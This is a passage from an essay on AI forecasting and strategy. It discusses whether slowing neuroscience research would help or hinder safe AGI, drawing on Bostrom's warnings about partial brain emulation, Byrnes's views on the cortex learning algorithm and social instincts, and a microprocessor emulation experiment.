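This loss is greatest when p is high, which is also when a slowdown hardly changes the date. In the example with invented dates, brain research has 29 years of work left in 2026 at the present pace and 49 after a slowdown. If current methods produce AGI in 2035, neuroscientists will have done about 31% of that work by then at the present pace, and 18% after a slowdown. AGI arrives in the same year either way, but after a slowdown its developers have less brain research to draw on. How much they lose depends on whether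 findings about brains apply to a system built differently. For a language model, studying the model itself is probably more useful than studying brains, because researchers can read and change every number in the model.

Faster neuroscience could also make things worse. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that a push for brain emulation might first produce an AI that imitates only parts of the brain. Researchers trying to copy a brain would learn some of its principles along the way, and a competitor could use those principles in an AI long before anyone had a complete map or a working copy. The AI's makers would not fully understand the parts they had imitated, and it would lack the familiar human character that made emulation attractive.

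Steven Byrnes argues that engineers need only the cortex's learning algorithm to build AGI, which suggests that the order of discoveries matters more than the overall pace. If researchers work out the learning algorithm before the social instincts, someone could build a powerful learner that doesn't care about people. Byrnes would therefore like researchers to study the instincts first. A slowdown in research on the cortex would give them more time to do that, while a slowdown in research on the brainstem and hypothalamus, where he thinks the instincts mostly originate, would make it more likely that the learning algorithm is understood first.

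The microprocessor experiment is a reason to doubt Bostrom's sequence, because a simulation built from a map of the chip ran the games without revealing the principles by which the chip worked. If brains are similar, researchers could emulate one before they had a usable theory of how it works, provided they could measure how its neurons behave. A slowdown in neuroscience would then favour emulation if it mainly affected theory, and brain-like AI if it mainly affected mapping. Either way, AGI built by extending current methods might arrive first.
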